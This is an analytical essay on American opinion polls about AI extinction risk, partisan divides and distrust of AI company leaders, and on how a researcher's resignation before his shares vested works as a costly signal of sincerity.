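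Questions about being "concerned" tend to produce high figures, but the wording is ambiguous, as a commenter pointed out under *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a forum discussion of an early YouGov poll. One person may answer based on how likely they think extinction is, while another may say they are very concerned because extinction would be terrible, even if it is unlikely.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

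To measure a change, a pollster has to ask similar samples the same question before and after. Reuters and Ipsos had been asking Americans since March what effect AI was having on society. The share who said it was negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. If the August sample was about the same size as September's, chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference, since the margin of error for the difference between two such polls is nearly four points.

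In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, which the pollsters describe as little changed from March. This is some evidence that the warnings did not make people much gloomier about AI in general. But people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to cause more trouble in everyday life.

YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In a survey of 1,989 adults on 20 November 2023, 18% were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 with those from September 2026.

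| Share concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

The increase among liberals is unlikely to be chance. Even if each survey had included only 300 liberals, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than eight points. But the surveys were three years apart, so they don't show how much of the increase came in September 2026. Some of it probably came earlier, since YouGov found during 2025 that concern on the same question had grown since March of that year. On 18 August 2026, three weeks before Coxon resigned, the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reported that Americans had become more worried about AI over the years.

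Conservatives and liberals were almost equally concerned in 2023, but by 2026 the issue had polarised. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows the same division. In late September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Republicans may have followed Trump in dismissing the warnings, but the polls don't test that. In the Politico poll, Trump's voters still favoured a pause by 44% to 40%.

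By October pollsters were asking more about the pace of AI and ordinary harms. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Eight in ten also wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

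These figures show that Americans were still more worried about hacking and jobs after a month of headlines about extinction. Quinnipiac likewise found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, compared with 33% who were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines had given a similar result. Jack Stilgoe of University College London warned in Prospect against building regulation around "a future fantasy", but his fear is about what legislators do, which the polls don't measure.

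### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had little, and only 3% had a lot. Since 74% had little or no trust in these leaders and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, at least 47% must have been both distrustful and concerned (74 + 73 − 100).

At a minimum, therefore, nearly half the country worries about a danger that company leaders warn of but trusts those leaders little. Their fears may come from films, other experts or news of the Hugging Face incident. They may also think the leaders are honest about the danger but can't be relied on to prevent it. Quinnipiac asked about trust in general, so we can't tell from the 74% how many people think the warnings are insincere.

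An earlier poll suggests that many people see the leaders of AI companies as self-interested. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May survey of 2,064 adults on why they think AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities said the companies want to gain more power and to replace human workers, while smaller majorities said they want to advance science and medicine.

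This kind of distrust can increase support for rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. People could give these answers whether they fully believed Amodei's essay or saw it as a sales pitch.

People can agree with a pollster that AI is dangerous without making it a political priority, though. In the poll that Jain reported in June, just 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't put it in their top two, which leaves only about 2% who thought extinction likely and did. On these rounded figures, people who expected extinction were barely more likely than everyone else to rank AI that high (about 7%, compared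 with 5% or 6%).

Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care", since a voter can care about an issue that is only their third priority. Some may also think that politicians can do nothing about it. The poll came before the events of the autumn, and pollsters would have to repeat the ranking question to find out whether those events changed anyone's priorities.

### What Coxon gave up

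A costly signal is an act that would be expensive for someone who did not believe what they were saying. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own their shares, and that he left after four. He therefore gave up all his Anthropic equity in a year when, according to Globes, investors expected the company to be worth about $2 trillion. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Researchers at other companies had resigned over safety before, but Mills presumes their shares had already vested.

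Coxon hasn't said how much the shares he gave up would have been worth, and he kept his equity in OpenAI. He would still gain if talk of powerful AI raised that company's value, though he would lose if it led to a pause. Kantrowitz also points out that people who speak out against AI companies can expect podcast invitations, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. But a researcher who wanted both the money and the fame could have waited two months. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which someone interested only in attention might have left out.

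An example with invented numbers shows how a sacrifice can be strong evidence of sincerity. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a researcher who warns of extinction believes the warning. A researcher who believes it has a 5% chance of resigning before their shares vest, and one who doesn't has a 0.5% chance. The resignation is ten times as likely from a believer, so it raises the listener's estimate from 50% to 91%.

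Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question from whether a researcher is sincere. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Suppose also that 30% of researchers at companies like Anthropic would sincerely believe in the danger if it were real, and 20% would if it weren't, partly because Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI. In 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and a randomly chosen researcher believes in it in 30 of those. The researcher also believes in it in 180 of the other 900. So even if the listener is certain that the researcher is sincere, the estimate that the danger is real rises only from 10% to about 14% (30 in 210).

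Even that is too much for a researcher who was not picked at random, since the public heard from Coxon because he resigned and his post spread. At least one employee across several AI companies would probably be frightened enough to leave whether or not the danger was real. Hubinger's agreement adds something because he is senior and knows Anthropic's safety work well. The share of people with his access who agree with him would be more informative, as would the number who have looked at the same evidence and are not worried.

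### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how a speaker's interests affect an audience. People read an interview in which a criminal or a prosecutor argued for giving the courts either more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that courts should have less power, which would have helped him. When he argued for more, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor.

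An AI executive who asks for regulation resembles the criminal who asks for stronger courts only if the audience thinks regulation would hurt the executive. Everyone understands why a criminal would want weak courts, but many people suspect, as Jones does, that AI companies want rules because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply with them, or, as Serazio does, that talk of danger raises share prices. Listeners who share either suspicion won't see Amodei's essay as an argument against his own interest, so they will give him no extra credit for it.

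In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber ran online surveys in which participants read about a climate researcher who advised people to save energy. Participants found the researcher less credible, and were less inclined to follow the advice, when the researcher's own energy use was high rather than low. In a study published in 2019, the researcher regained much of the lost credibility if they had since cut their energy use.

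By analogy, people who help build AI while warning that it might kill everyone should lose credibility, and someone who stops building it should recover some. This may be one reason Coxon's post attracted so much attention though it contained little new. Hubinger and Amodei can answer, as Neel Nanda does, that they do more good by staying, but that argument takes longer to explain than a resignation.

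Both experiments measured persuasion, not accuracy. A researcher's flights don't affect the climate record, so an audience that ignores sound advice because the adviser flies is making a mistake. When listeners can check a claim themselves, they have little need to consider the speaker's sacrifices. But they can't yet check whether AI will become able to kill everyone by 2030, so the speaker's conduct is one of the few things they can judge.

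Criminals and climate researchers are also imperfect stand-ins for AI companies. For a direct test, researchers could show several groups the same warning, attributed in each group to a different speaker: a chief executive who owns shares, an employee who resigned after receiving shares, one who resigned before receiving any, and a professor with no connection to the industry. They would need to ask participants what they thought the speaker stood to gain, because the Walster experiment suggests that this affects the result. They should also ask separately whether the speaker is sincere, whether the danger is real and when it might arrive, because a sacrifice could strongly affect judgments of sincerity but barely change the other answers.
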